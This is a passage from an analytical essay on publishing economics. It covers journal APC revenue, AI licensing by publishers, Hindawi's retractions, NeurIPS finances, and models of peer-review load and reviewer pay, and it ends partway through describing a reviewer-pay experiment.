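Springer Nature's accounts come closest to showing what a journal earns from one more paper. The company divides its research revenue into contracted income, chiefly subscriptions and read-and-publish agreements, and transactional income, which is mostly APCs but also includes print books and advertising. Transactional income was €613 million in 2025, or 40 percent of research revenue. It grew 14 percent while contracted income grew 2 percent, so it supplied more than four-fifths of the year's increase. The company attributes the growth to an "exceptional increase in the number of published articles". Open-access journals were again a main source of growth in early 2026, according to Quartr's *Springer Nature (SPG) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

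That 40 percent is only a rough guide to how much income depends on volume. It is too high because it includes books and advertising, and too low because some read-and-publish agreements pay more when researchers publish more. Such agreements covered over 63,000 of Springer Nature's open-access articles in 2025. The company tells investors that under open access its revenue follows "article output and service instead of fixed payments to access content". It also uses the number of articles submitted and published as a measure of its journals' productivity. Vines blamed this practice for publishers' reluctance to put any obstacle in an author's way.

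Elsevier looks less exposed, because subscriptions made up 80 percent of its revenue in 2025 and transactions 20 percent. But its parent company, RELX, sells open-access publishing as part of subscription deals, so the 80 percent includes some payment for publishing. Journal publishing brings in about 55 percent of Elsevier's revenue, and RELX attributes growth in that business to volume.

MDPI and Frontiers would be the best test of the claim, because they depend almost entirely on APCs and have no large subscription business to offset the revenue lost if output fell. Both are privately owned, however, and publish no comparable accounts.

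The second premise holds for the big publishers insofar as they earn more when they publish more. Their accounts do not show that they earn more from AI-generated papers. No publisher reports how many of its accepted papers a language model wrote, and new journals, more research in Asia or easier transfers could each explain part of the growth. The big publishers are also publishing a smaller share of submissions, which does not fit a policy of accepting everything.

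RELX reports that the acceptance rate for papers that reach peer review has risen by about five percentage points on Elsevier's new submission platform. RELX credits better feedback to authors, but the rate would also rise if editors desk-rejected more weak papers, because reviewers would then receive a stronger set.

### Selling articles and tools to AI users

Publishers also earn money from AI more directly, by licensing their books and articles to companies that train language models or build products on them. Wiley earned $40 million this way in fiscal 2025 and $29 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025). That was about 7 percent of its revenue for the quarter. Research Information reports that Wiley's AI revenue for the full year was $49 million, so well over half came in the first quarter.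 This suggests that a year's AI revenue can depend on a few large deals. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024.

Much of this money comes from outside journal publishing. MarketBeat reports that $29 million of Wiley's $40 million came from its Learning division, which sells textbooks and courses. A licence also pays for an existing archive, so a journal does not earn more each time it accepts another paper.

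If anything, licensing papers to AI companies gives publishers a reason to be choosy. Their selling point is that experts have checked the content, and AI companies can generate unlimited machine-written text without paying anyone for it. An archive known to contain a lot of such text would be harder to sell. It is hard to know how much this influences publishers, because the editors who accept papers do not negotiate the licences, and buyers may not notice a slow decline in quality.

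The companies also sell AI tools to researchers. Elsevier launched ScienceDirect AI, which summarises and compares articles, in early 2025 and a research assistant called LeapSpace that November. Springer Nature is testing Nature Research Assistant, which helps researchers read and synthesise the literature. A publisher that sells such tools would find it awkward to ban all use of AI in research. It can still refuse a manuscript that nobody has checked, and the value of its tools also depends on the quality of the articles they draw on.

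### Would a higher APC put authors off?

The available evidence suggests that publishers face only a mild trade-off between raising the APC and keeping submissions up. According to *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026), Asai (2024) found that submissions to fully open-access journals at two publishers were relatively inelastic, meaning that a 10 percent increase in the APC reduces submissions by less than 10 percent.

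Suppose the journal in the example raises its APC by 10 percent, to $2,750, and loses 5 percent of its submissions. At a 10 percent acceptance rate, its surplus rises from $90,000 to about $109,000. The break-even acceptance rate falls from 5.3 to 4.7 percent, so a higher APC makes the journal more willing to handle weak manuscripts.

It makes sense that authors respond so little to price, since someone with a 5 percent chance of acceptance at a journal charging $2,500 expects to pay only $125, and often a grant or a university pays even that. An APC therefore deters people less than a submission fee would if they can produce a manuscript in an afternoon and send out many, hoping one is accepted. Asai's result covers only two publishers, though, and authors may become more sensitive to price if funders limit what they will pay, a possibility that Springer Nature lists among its risks.

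Some evidence also links high APCs to careless AI use in published papers. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) collected 500 published papers containing phrases that authors had apparently copied from a chatbot by accident, such as "as an AI language model". Thirty-three of the journals involved appear in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a list of open-access journals that meet basic standards. Of these 33, 85 percent charged authors, compared with 34 percent of the other journals in the directory. Among the journals that charged, the median APC was $1,982 for those with a suspect paper and $842 for the rest.

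This fits the idea that APC income makes journals lax, but journal size may explain it just as well. In a separate comparison using a database of citation rankings, journals with suspect papers had published a median of 363 papers in 2023, compared with 42 for other journals. A journal that publishes about nine times as many papers has many more chances to miss a suspect paper, even if it checks each one equally well.

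Glynn's full collection differs from the directory sample. Major publishers produced only 13 percent of the suspect journal articles, and the median charge, where Glynn could find one, was $150. At that price, a journal that spent $100 on handling each submission would have to accept two-thirds of them to break even, even if publishing cost nothing. Very cheap journals can survive only by accepting nearly everything or checking almost nothing, so the second premise is easy to accept for them.

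### Hindawi and the cost of losing a reputation

Publishers reply that their reputation is worth more to them than any batch of APCs, and some have learned this by losing money. Wiley bought Hindawi, an open-access publisher with more than 200 journals, for $298 million in January 2021. Hindawi relied heavily on special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme assembled by a guest editor from outside the journal. Paper mills exploited these issues on a huge scale, using guest editors and reviewers who were complicit or did not exist.

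Wiley paused the special issues in late 2022. In March 2023 Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from Web of Science, the citation database it runs. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers that year. In December Wiley announced that it would drop the Hindawi name. It expected the affair to cost it $35 million to $40 million in revenue over the financial year.

The lost revenue comes to $4,400 to $5,000 per retraction when divided among the 8,000 papers, more than twice the $1,900 that the invented journal clears on an acceptance. With this loss as L in the formula and a 10 percent acceptance rate, the class stops being profitable once about a fifth of the accepted papers are retracted.

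The estimate is crude. It overstates the loss by counting revenue rather than profit, but it also leaves out the following years and much of what Wiley paid for the company, which makes it too low. Still, it suggests that damage to its reputation can hurt a journal financially if it publishes fraud on a large scale, and that a few bad papers among many acceptable ones cost much less than they bring in.

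Removal from Web of Science can sharply reduce a journal's output and revenue, even without a mass retraction. MDPI's *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* was one of the largest journals in the world, with roughly 17,000 articles in 2022. Clarivate removed it in early 2023 because it had published too much outside its subject. In 2024 it published fewer than 2,000 articles. At the example's APC of $2,500, publishing 15,000 fewer articles would reduce the journal's revenue by $37.5 million a year.

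A journal that leaves Web of Science loses its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it, and many universities give credit only for papers in journals that the database covers. Once papers in the journal stopped counting towards promotion, authors who had published there to raise their publication counts had little reason to pay to do so again. That loss of credit, more than a sudden drop in authors' opinion of the journal, probably explains why they left within a few weeks.

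The threat works best on a publisher with a valuable name and on a journal whose authors need the listing. Springer Nature calls the reputation of its brands its most valuable asset, and it values the brands it has acquired, mainly Nature and Springer, at €955 million on its balance sheet. That is more than half of its annual revenue from research publishing, so the company has good reason to keep obvious fraud out. A new journal has less reputation to lose, although it may need to behave well until a major database admits it.

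Publishers can be paid for fraudulent papers before they face any consequences. Hindawi's journals had collected APCs on the fraudulent papers long before the retractions began, and more than two years passed between Wiley's purchase and the removals from Web of Science. Catching a bad paper takes someone willing to look for it, and publishers know they miss some. RELX's *2025 Annual Report on Form 20-F* (2026), a filing for US investors, lists the risk that Elsevier will fail to detect fraudulent papers. If language models make fakes harder to spot, the delay may grow, and publishers may be paid for more fake papers before anyone objects.

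Damage to a journal's reputation also depends on someone finding a fault that justifies a penalty. A fabricated dataset can lead to a retraction, and a run of off-topic papers can get a journal removed from a database. A competent AI-generated paper that restates a known result will usually lead to neither. Most readers will ignore it, but the author will still list it on a CV and the publisher will keep the article processing charge.

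## What a conference earns from one more paper

The big machine-learning conferences charge no article processing charge (APC) and usually nothing to submit a paper. The only income they can count on from an accepted paper is the registration fee of the author who presents it.

### Where the money comes from

The non-profit foundation that runs NeurIPS files a public tax return every year. Siviq's *Neural Information Processing* reproduces the return for June 2024 to May 2025, which covers the December 2024 meeting in Vancouver:

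| Income | | Spending | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fees | $8.25 million | Conferences and meetings | $5.61 million |
| Contributions | $5.09 million | Outside management | $2.07 million |
| Investments | $1.23 million | Rent | $1.36 million |
| Hotel rebates and other | $0.59 million | Grants | $0.30 million |
| | | Other | $0.63 million |
| **Total** | **$15.16 million** | **Total** | **$9.98 million** |

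Sponsors probably gave nearly all the contributions the NeurIPS foundation received in the year of its 2019 meeting. ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*, a collection of the foundation's tax data, lists $3.7 million in contributions for that year, and NeurIPS (2020) reports the same amount from sponsors.

The foundation has no shareholders or employees and does not pay its officers, so no individual receives the $5.2 million surplus. The surplus is almost equal to the contributions, so without sponsors the foundation would have roughly broken even. Contributions more than doubled in two years, from $2.0 million to $5.1 million, while registration income rose 58 percent. Companies sponsor the meeting to reach and recruit researchers, so the AI boom probably explains more of the growth in contributions than the number of papers does.

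NeurIPS's 2019 budget shows that registration fees covered the full $3.4 million cost of the scientific programme. Sponsors paid for the industry exhibition and for most of the travel grants, childcare and similar support. The meeting made a $3 million surplus, about half of which NeurIPS attributes to a 30 percent rise in registrations.

The organisers say they need savings because they sign contracts with halls and hotels up to five years ahead and must be able to survive losing a whole meeting. The foundation's net assets have since grown from $12.1 million in May 2020 to $22.3 million in May 2025, enough to cover more than two years' spending. It could therefore afford to accept fewer papers for a while.

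The pandemic showed how much the income depends on people attending in person. NeurIPS met online in 2020 and had 22,823 registrants, up from 13,000 the year before, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). But registration income fell from $5.3 million to $1.3 million, because online places cost much less. It fell slightly further in 2021, when authors submitted more than 9,000 papers.

The other large conferences have lower revenue. ICLR's revenue fell 58 percent in 2020, Siviq reports. In 2023 it was $1.9 million, including $1.6 million from registration and other programme income, according to Cause IQ. ICML had revenue of $4.3 million in 2018 and kept about a third of it as surplus, according to 990finder's *International Conference on Machine Learning*. Conferences run by a society, such as AAAI, ACM or IEEE, can also bring in membership fees, because members usually pay less to attend.

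### How much of it depends on papers

Figures from the Vancouver meeting can be used to estimate roughly what an accepted paper is worth. NeurIPS received 15,671 submissions and accepted 25.8 percent of them, according to the Japanese research centre RIKEN AIP (2024), or about 4,040 papers. The meeting had 19,756 attendees, including those online, and registration income averaged about $418 per attendee.

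If each accepted paper brought one person who would otherwise have stayed away, the conference earned about $1.7 million from accepted papers, or $418 per paper. That is a fifth of its registration income. But co-authors also come, and many other people attend because of the papers. If every registration depended on the papers, the conference earned about $2,040 per accepted paper. The true figure is between $418 and $2,040 per accepted paper, or $108 to $527 per submission, before subtracting the cost of hosting attendees. Even $2,040 is less than the $2,500 APC of the journal in the earlier example.

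A conference earns nothing extra from one more paper when the site is sold out, because the presenter takes a place that someone else would have paid for. NeurIPS spread its 2026 meeting over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. It guarantees one place per accepted paper in the main tracks, and co-authors compete with the public for the rest, according to its registration guide (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS reopened public registration for Sydney and Atlanta after dealing with authors and the waiting list, so those two sites were not sold out at that stage (NeurIPS, 2026).

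### Submissions and acceptances

The number of accepted papers has grown almost as fast as the number of submissions:

| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | | |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | about 4,040 | 25.8% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 7,896 | 25.7% |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 6,352 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,490 | 5,355 | 27.5% |
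| AAAI-26 | 23,680 | 4,167 | 17.6% |

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives the NeurIPS submission counts for 2021 and 2026. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) gives the numbers of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2026, and RIKEN AIP (2026) gives the ICML figures. The AAAI figures come from a RIKEN AIP (2025) announcement about AAAI-26, which labels them AAAI-25, apparently by mistake. The ICLR submission count comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026). It is slightly higher than the 18,800 given earlier, perhaps because one count leaves out withdrawn papers.

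ICML's submissions more than doubled in a year, according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*. ICLR 2027 had 40,500 submissions, well below the 60,000 or more that Arbuzov and colleagues had expected.

NeurIPS has kept its acceptance rate close to a quarter throughout. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions the steady rate while arguing that standards had held up. But a steady rate means steady standards only if the average submission is as good as before. A conference that still accepts a quarter of submissions has lowered its bar if AI has added many weak papers, and raised it if the average paper has improved.

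### What happens when submissions double

Suppose a conference receives S submissions and accepts a share a of them. Each accepted paper brings k people who would not otherwise have come. Each of them pays r to register and costs c to host, and the conference spends h on handling each submission. What it earns from papers is then:

*S[ak(r − c) − h]*

This is the journal formula with registrations in place of the APC. An invented conference receives 10,000 submissions and accepts 2,500. Each accepted paper brings two people, who pay $600 each and cost $400 each to host, and handling costs $10 per submission. Every submission gets three reviews of two hours each, the working figures that Arbuzov and colleagues use for NeurIPS. Submissions then double, and the organisers can keep either the acceptance rate or the number of accepted papers the same:

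| | Before | Doubled, same acceptance rate | Doubled, same number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Papers accepted | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Earned from papers | $900,000 | $1,800,000 | $800,000 |
| Reviewers' hours | 60,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Reviewers do an extra 60,000 hours of work, or 30 years of full-time work, whichever option the organisers choose. The conference gains $900,000 if it keeps the acceptance rate and loses $100,000 if it keeps the number of papers. More submissions therefore make a conference money only if it accepts more papers. At these prices, a class of submissions breaks even at an acceptance rate of only 2.5 percent.

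A conference that keeps the number of accepted papers fixed as submissions grow gains prestige instead, and so do the people whose papers got in, because researchers and hiring committees often treat a low acceptance rate as a sign of quality. The conference can gain this prestige without improving. If the 10,000 extra submissions are all worthless and reviewers reject every one, the conference accepts the same 2,500 papers as before, but its acceptance rate halves.

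Now suppose the organisers keep the acceptance rate at 25 percent and the extra papers are equally worthless. They would have to accept 5,000 of the original 10,000 papers, so the original authors' chances would double from 25 to 50 percent. The extra papers would then help the honest authors, at the expense of the reviewers and of anyone who relies on the conference to pick out good work. Real reviewers make mistakes, so some of the bad papers would get in too.

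NeurIPS has come very close to the fixed-rate case, with submissions rising 96 percent and accepted papers 95 percent between 2024 and 2026. By Arbuzov and colleagues' figures, reviewing took about 94,000 hours in 2024 and 184,000 in 2026, and three-quarters of the 2026 hours went to papers that NeurIPS rejected. The foundation's surplus for the year of the Vancouver meeting would have been enough to pay its reviewers about $55 an hour.

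It is harder to tell whether the growth since then has paid off financially. Attendance rose to about 26,400 in 2025 and, according to Sokolov and Kogan, to about 35,000 in 2026, which should have raised income considerably. But hosting costs rise in jumps, not smoothly as the invented example assumes, because a conference that outgrows its hall may have to rent a second one on another continent. The accounts above do not cover the three-site meeting.

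### The duty to review

Large conferences have tried to make reviewer numbers keep pace with submissions by requiring authors to review. Each submission is supposed to name one of its authors as a reciprocal reviewer, who will review other people's papers. If every paper needs three reviews and brings one new reviewer who writes three, the conference can grow indefinitely without anyone doing more work.

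In practice, many papers add no reviewer. ICLR and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accept only reviewers with a suitable publication record, and one qualified author can cover several of their own papers. ICLR estimates that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers. Baumann and colleagues count 75,800 reviews for that meeting, or 3.9 per paper. If each of the other 80 percent had added a different reviewer, those reviewers would have written about 4.9 reviews each. The load per reviewer is higher when papers share co-authors, though outside volunteers reduce it.

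The papers with no author serving as a reviewer also tended to be weaker. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. About 40 percent had authors who submitted more than one such paper. The organisers say many of these papers were clearly low-quality or AI-generated, but many others were excellent. ICLR has since limited how many such papers a new author can submit.

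A conference could get more reviewers by dropping the requirement for a publication record, but this would not add experienced ones. If NeurIPS's reviewer pool had grown in line with submissions since 2021, at least 70 percent of its 2026 reviewers would not have been in the 2021 pool, even if nobody had left. Newcomers can be careful reviewers, but ICLR's organisers warn that people at the very start of their careers may miss common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge whether a finding is new. Well-written AI-generated papers are likely to contain such mistakes or present known findings as new.

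Experienced reviewers often decline invitations. To review proposals for its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of the best reviewers in past years, and recruited 353. The response to invitations to review papers may differ, because workshop proposals are not papers and some of these people were probably already reviewing for the main conference. NeurIPS also gives its top reviewers free registration, which is a modest reward for someone whose employer would have paid for it.

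It is less clear that growth has made decisions worse. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees separately review a sample of that year's submissions. In each experiment, roughly one in two papers that got past one committee failed with the other. Attendance grew more than sixfold between the two experiments, so if newer reviewers were making decisions more random, the experiments did not detect it. But decisions were already quite random in 2014, and both experiments predate ChatGPT.

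Arbuzov and colleagues argue that a conference can manage with reviewers who have less expertise if it uses more of them. They propose that every submission should supply one reader, who needs no qualifications. Twenty readers would rank a short summary of each paper, and only the best-ranked papers would get full reviews. In their simulation, the conference chose papers better than it does now as long as readers were less than about six times as inconsistent as today's reviewers. No conference has tried the whole scheme, and extra readers help only when their mistakes differ. If all twenty are impressed by the same polished but empty summary, averaging their rankings won't correct the mistake.

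Requiring authors to review gives conferences a way to punish careless reviewers, because those reviewers have their own papers at stake. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers after catching reviewers using language models they had agreed not to use. Such penalties may improve reviews by people who are able to review well, but they cannot give other reviewers the skills they lack.

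### Proceedings paid for by the paper

NeurIPS cannot accept every paper, because people attend partly to see work that has passed a difficult selection. Other conferences depend less on being selective. Some publishers run proceedings series that collect papers from many small meetings and charge the organisers or authors for each paper. These authors mainly want a publication that their university will count, and a high acceptance rate does not prevent that.

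Suppose a conference series charges $150 per paper, spends $50 on publishing it and spends $10 on handling each submission. If it accepts 80 percent of submissions, it makes an average of $70 per submission. If it became as selective as NeurIPS, it would make $15, losing more than three-quarters of its profit, and it might never become prestigious enough to make up the difference. The second premise fits this kind of conference much better than it fits NeurIPS. As with Hindawi's journals, the main financial threat to such a series is that a citation database will stop listing it.

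## Unpaid review as a shared resource

Selective journals and conferences depend on reviewers they rarely pay, so the third premise is easy to accept in outline. The size of the burden on reviewers is less certain, as is whether one journal's submissions use up reviewers that other journals need.

### What reviewing costs

The best-known estimate of the time spent on peer review is for 2020. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe started with the 4.7 million articles that journals published that year. They assumed that journals accept 55 percent of the papers they send to reviewers, which adds 3.8 million papers that were reviewed but rejected. They counted three reviews for each accepted paper, one of them after revision, and two for each rejected paper, for a total of 21.8 million reviews. At six hours per review, the total is 131 million hours, equivalent to about 65,000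 people working full time for a year.

Aczel and colleagues valued this work using the average of postdoctoral researchers' and full professors' salaries. They estimated that an hour of a US reviewer's time was worth $69 and that all reviewing by US researchers was worth $1.5 billion, compared with $627 million for China and $391 million for the UK. On these figures, three reviews by US researchers are worth about $1,250, half the APC of the hypothetical journal in the earlier example.

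The estimate is rough. Publons, a company that tracks reviewing, based the number of reviews per paper on its general knowledge of the industry. The six hours come from surveys that asked reviewers how long they took. Three surveys gave typical times of 5, 6 and 8.5 hours, which would put the total between 109 million and 185 million hours.

Submissions have also grown a great deal since 2020. Aczel and colleagues assumed that of every 100 submissions, editors desk-reject 45, reject 25 after review and accept 30, which takes 140 reviews. At those rates, the 7.3 million manuscripts that Elsevier and Springer Nature received in 2025 would take 61 million hours to review. Working back from the 1.33 million articles they published gives only 37 million hours. The estimates differ because the two publishers now publish about 18 of every 100 submissions, not 30. If editors desk-rejected most of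 the extra papers, the lower estimate is closer to the truth.

Paying for even 37 million hours of review would have cost $1.2 billion at the Chinese hourly rate and $2.6 billion at the American one. The parts of the two companies that publish journals made roughly $1.9 billion in adjusted operating profit that year, some of it from Elsevier's databases. Unless the publishers raised their prices, paying reviewers at academic salaries would have taken well over half of that profit, and possibly all of it.

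Universities pay for the time academics spend reviewing during working hours, and reviewers give up their own time when they review in the evening. Neither keeps track of this time. Aczel and colleagues know of no university with an explicit policy on how much time its staff should spend reviewing. Daniel Gorelick, a US biologist who edits the journal *Biology Open*, told Wilson (2026) in an interview for *ECR Asks* that academics' contracts at the leading US research universities don't mention reviewing, and that it counts for nothing in hiring, annual evaluations or promotion.

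A manuscript takes up reviewers' time only if an editor sends it out. *Organization Science* sent out 30 percent of its most AI-written submissions and 56 percent of its least AI-written ones. With two reviewers spending six hours each, the average submission took 3.7 hours of reviewers' time in the first group and 6.8 in the second. Desk rejection therefore kept the most AI-written submissions from taking more than their share of reviewers' time. However, reviewers spent more hours on that group for each paper that the editors invited back for revision, roughly 75 compared with a little over 50 in the least AI-written group, excluding papers with no decision yet.

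### Why more reviewers say no

The submission system ScholarOne handles about a quarter of the world's scholarly articles, according to Silverchair (2026). Reviewers accepted 43 percent of the invitations sent through it in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024, according to NISO's summary of Silverchair's data, *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Editors needed 2.3 invitations to get one review in 2018 and now need 4.5.

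The amount of reviewing seems to have held steady or grown slightly. Reviewers accepted about half as large a share of invitations in 2024 as in 2018, but the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period. If editors sent 100 invitations in 2018 and 200 in 2024, 43 people agreed in 2018 and 44 in 2024. The pool of reviewers on the system grew by 54 percent, so the average person in it agreed to about a third fewer reviews. Some of the newcomers may be people who registered once as authors and whom editors seldom ask.

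Low acceptance of review invitations can also result from inviting the wrong people. Silverchair calls this a "targeting problem", because the search methods editors use most work worst, and people are most likely to accept when they already have a relationship with the journal or editor. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States, the UK and Western Europe. A journal that keeps inviting the same American professors may therefore have trouble finding reviewers even when plenty of capable people would accept.

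Journals and authors lose time when invitations to review fail. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who refuse or never answer, about five days per failed invitation. An editor who invites one person at a time would lose about 18 days this way for each review obtained.

The decline began long before ChatGPT. Achim cites Fox and co-authors' study of six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015. Both this study and the 22 percent figure predate the surge in submissions in early 2026, so neither can show how reviewers are responding to AI-generated papers.

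### A model of who submits

A shortage of reviewers can slow journals down. Bergstrom and Gross argue that it also encourages authors to submit papers they would otherwise have kept back. Their model, published in *PLOS Biology* in February 2026, adapts one that the economists Adda and Ottaviani built to study competitions for grants.

In the model, every author already has a finished manuscript and a rough idea of how good it is. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of all manuscripts, k, and a less selective "mega-journal" publishes the rest. The prize, v, is what an author gains by publishing in the elite journal now instead of the mega-journal later. Submitting to the elite journal has a cost, c, which includes the delay if the paper fails. If a is the paper's chance of acceptance, the author submits when:

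*v × a ≥ c*

If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, authors submit when they have at least a 20 percent chance of acceptance; if it is worth ten times the cost, a 10 percent chance is enough. Reviewers then give each submission a score, which is also an imperfect guide to quality, and the journal sets its pass mark to fill its pages exactly.

Solving their equations shows how much the review load, the number of manuscripts reviewers must read, depends on authors' restraint. The table uses one of their illustrative settings, in which the journal has room for 20 papers out of an original 100 and sends every submission to reviewers. Authors' and reviewers' errors in judging quality are initially both as large, on average, as the real differences in quality between papers.

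| Situation | Manuscripts written | Prize divided by cost | Submitted to the elite journal | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | 55 | 20 |
| Reviewers' errors twice as large | 100 | 5 | 66 | 20 |
| Submitting costs half as much | 100 | 10 | 74 | 20 |
| Both changes together | 100 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Twice as many manuscripts | 200 | 5 | 62 | 20 |
| Twice as many, and submitting costs half as much | 200 | 10 | 94 | 20 |

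Less accurate reviewing attracts more submissions because acceptance depends more on chance, which improves the odds for weak papers and lowers them for strong ones. In the table, doubling the reviewers' errors brings in 11 more papers, all from authors who had previously thought their work too weak to submit.

Bergstrom and Gross add that more submissions can make reviewing less accurate. Editors ask their best reviewers first, so when submissions rise they must either give those people more work or invite others who judge less well. When reviews are less accurate, authors screen their own papers less, which brings in still more submissions. If the cost of submitting halves and reviewers stay as accurate as before, submissions rise from 55 to 74. If the extra load also doubles reviewers' errors, submissions reach 90.

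Bergstrom and Gross think this loop is unlikely, under reasonable assumptions, to continue until every author submits every paper, though in principle it could. They expect it to make shocks last longer. After a temporary surge, reviewing remains poor for a while, which keeps submissions high. They suggest this as one reason why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the pandemic may have persisted.

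The weakest step in the loop is the claim that a heavier load makes reviews less accurate. The claim is plausible, but Bergstrom and Gross assume it without measuring it. The repeated NeurIPS experiment is evidence against a strong effect, at least at the conference's 2021 submission volume.

### Where AI enters the model

By making papers easier to write, ChatGPT first increases the number of manuscripts competing for the same pages. This is not a fall in c, because c is the cost of submitting a manuscript, and authors in the model have already written theirs.

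Doubling the number of manuscripts, by itself, raises submissions to the elite journal only from 55 to 62, because more authors decide not to submit when they realise it has become harder to get into. Submissions to the mega-journal rise from 80 to 180. The calculation assumes that the new manuscripts are as good on average as the old ones and that their authors can judge them equally well.

AI does more damage in the model if it also makes submitting easier. Halving the burden of submitting and doubling the number of manuscripts raises submissions to 94. A language model can reformat a manuscript for another journal or write the cover letter, but it does not shorten the wait for a decision, which may be the larger part of the burden. The wait may matter less, however, to an author who can produce another paper in the meantime. A four-month wait affects someone with one manuscript a year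 much more than someone with twenty.

AI could also make reviewing less accurate. If polished prose hides weak arguments, as several editors have complained, reviewers' scores become a less reliable measure of quality, and more authors will submit weak papers in the hope that they are accepted.

The number of journals also matters because a rejected author can submit to another one. Bergstrom and Gross extend the model to several equally good journals and find, in a numerical example, that readers get better papers while reviewers and authors are worse off. Authors with little chance of acceptance are less inclined to submit at all, but those who do can try several journals, and new reviewers read the same manuscript at each one. When reviews are inaccurate, authors also learn less about their paper from a rejection, so they keep submitting for longer.

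In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their work is and have unlimited journals to try. Only the best papers are submitted, and all of them are eventually accepted. Peer review then serves only to deter authors from submitting weaker papers. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting once, the weakest paper worth submitting has a 20 percent chance of acceptance at each journal, so it goes through five journals on average. If publication is worth ten times the cost, that paper goes through ten.

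This suggests that journals waste a lot of reviewers' effort by repeating reviews. Bergstrom and Gross recommend that journals pass on their reviews when they reject a paper, and that editors judge revised manuscripts themselves more often. By Aczel and colleagues' figures, ending outside review of revised papers would save 4.7 million reviews a year, more than a fifth of the total. The share of hours saved would be smaller, because a second review usually takes less time than the first.

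### The reviewer commons

Desk rejection is the obvious defence against too many submissions. In the version of the model with one elite journal, it helps everyone. Reviewers read fewer papers, readers get better ones, and fewer authors waste time on submissions that will fail. The benefit shrinks as editors get worse at spotting weak papers on their own.

Most journals draw on the same reviewers as their competitors. Ecologists have called this shared pool the reviewer commons, after the common pasture that each farmer has reason to overgraze. Bergstrom and Gross argue that sharing reviewers leads journals to desk-reject too few papers, because a journal gets the whole benefit of a review but shares the resulting loss of reviewer availability with other journals.

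In a hypothetical example, ten equal journals share a pool of reviewers, and one of them receives a doubtful manuscript. Two reviews would improve its decision, which would be worth $200 to that journal. The same reviewers' time would be worth $800 to the ten journals together if it were spent on better papers, so the editor should reject the manuscript without review. But the journal's share of the $800 is only $80, so it gains $120 by sending the paper out. If only three journals shared the pool, its share would be $267 and it would reject the paper.

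Journals do respond to the shortage. In Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot*, editors say they now reject more papers at the initial stage to spare reviewers, although this takes more of their own time. The rise in desk rejections that Dahl reports is compatible with the commons argument, which predicts that journals will desk-reject too few papers, not that they will desk-reject none. Nobody has measured how much desk rejection would be enough.

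A journal that sends out worthless manuscripts may also bear part of the burden it places on reviewers. Reviewers know which editor sent them the manuscript and may refuse that editor's next request. This gives some protection to small fields, where editors and reviewers know each other. The protection is weaker when a large publisher invites strangers by automated email.

Bergstrom and Gross acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Authors in the model cannot improve their papers, whereas real authors decide how much work to do before submitting, and may do less if they expect a round of revisions anyway. When the model includes several journals, they are identical, and rejected authors do not learn what the reviewers thought. The analysis of desk rejection at competing journals uses a separate, simpler model that resembles the standard economic theory of a few firms sharing a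 market. The measure of readers' welfare ignores how quickly papers appear. The model can therefore show the direction of the pressures, but the numbers in the table are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts.

### Why journals rarely pay

If journals paid reviewers what their time was worth, each journal would bear the full cost of its own reviews, which all journals now share. In the example, a journal would not pay $800 for two reviews to gain $200. Journals could also raise pay to recruit more reviewers when submissions rise. Bergstrom and Gross write that journals now lack this standard way to increase supply because they don't pay reviewers.

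In 1998, the economists Engers and Gans offered an explanation for why journals don't pay reviewers. In their model, reviewers care about the journal's quality, so they worry about what will happen to a paper if they refuse to review it. Payment makes other people more willing to review, so each reviewer worries less about refusing.

Suppose a review takes $400 worth of someone's time, and that person would regard it as a $1,000 loss if nobody suitable reviewed the paper. If refusing creates a 50 percent chance of that loss, the expected loss is $500, so the person accepts without pay. If payment makes others more willing to review and the chance falls to 20 percent, the expected loss from refusing is only $200. The journal must then pay at least $200 to cover the rest of the time for a review it previously got for free.

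An editor may therefore find that a modest payment buys very little. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie (2026) draws on this model to treat the supply of careful reviewing as almost fixed, so journals have to ration it. Fourie adds that current prices are far too low to test this, since only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge even a submission fee.

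### Three trials of reviewer pay

Experimental results are more mixed. Chetty, Saez and Sándor ran the first large experiment, at the *Journal of Public Economics*, and published it in 2014. They randomly assigned about 1,500 referees to one of four groups. The first had six weeks to report and the second had four. The third had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The fourth had six weeks but knew that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

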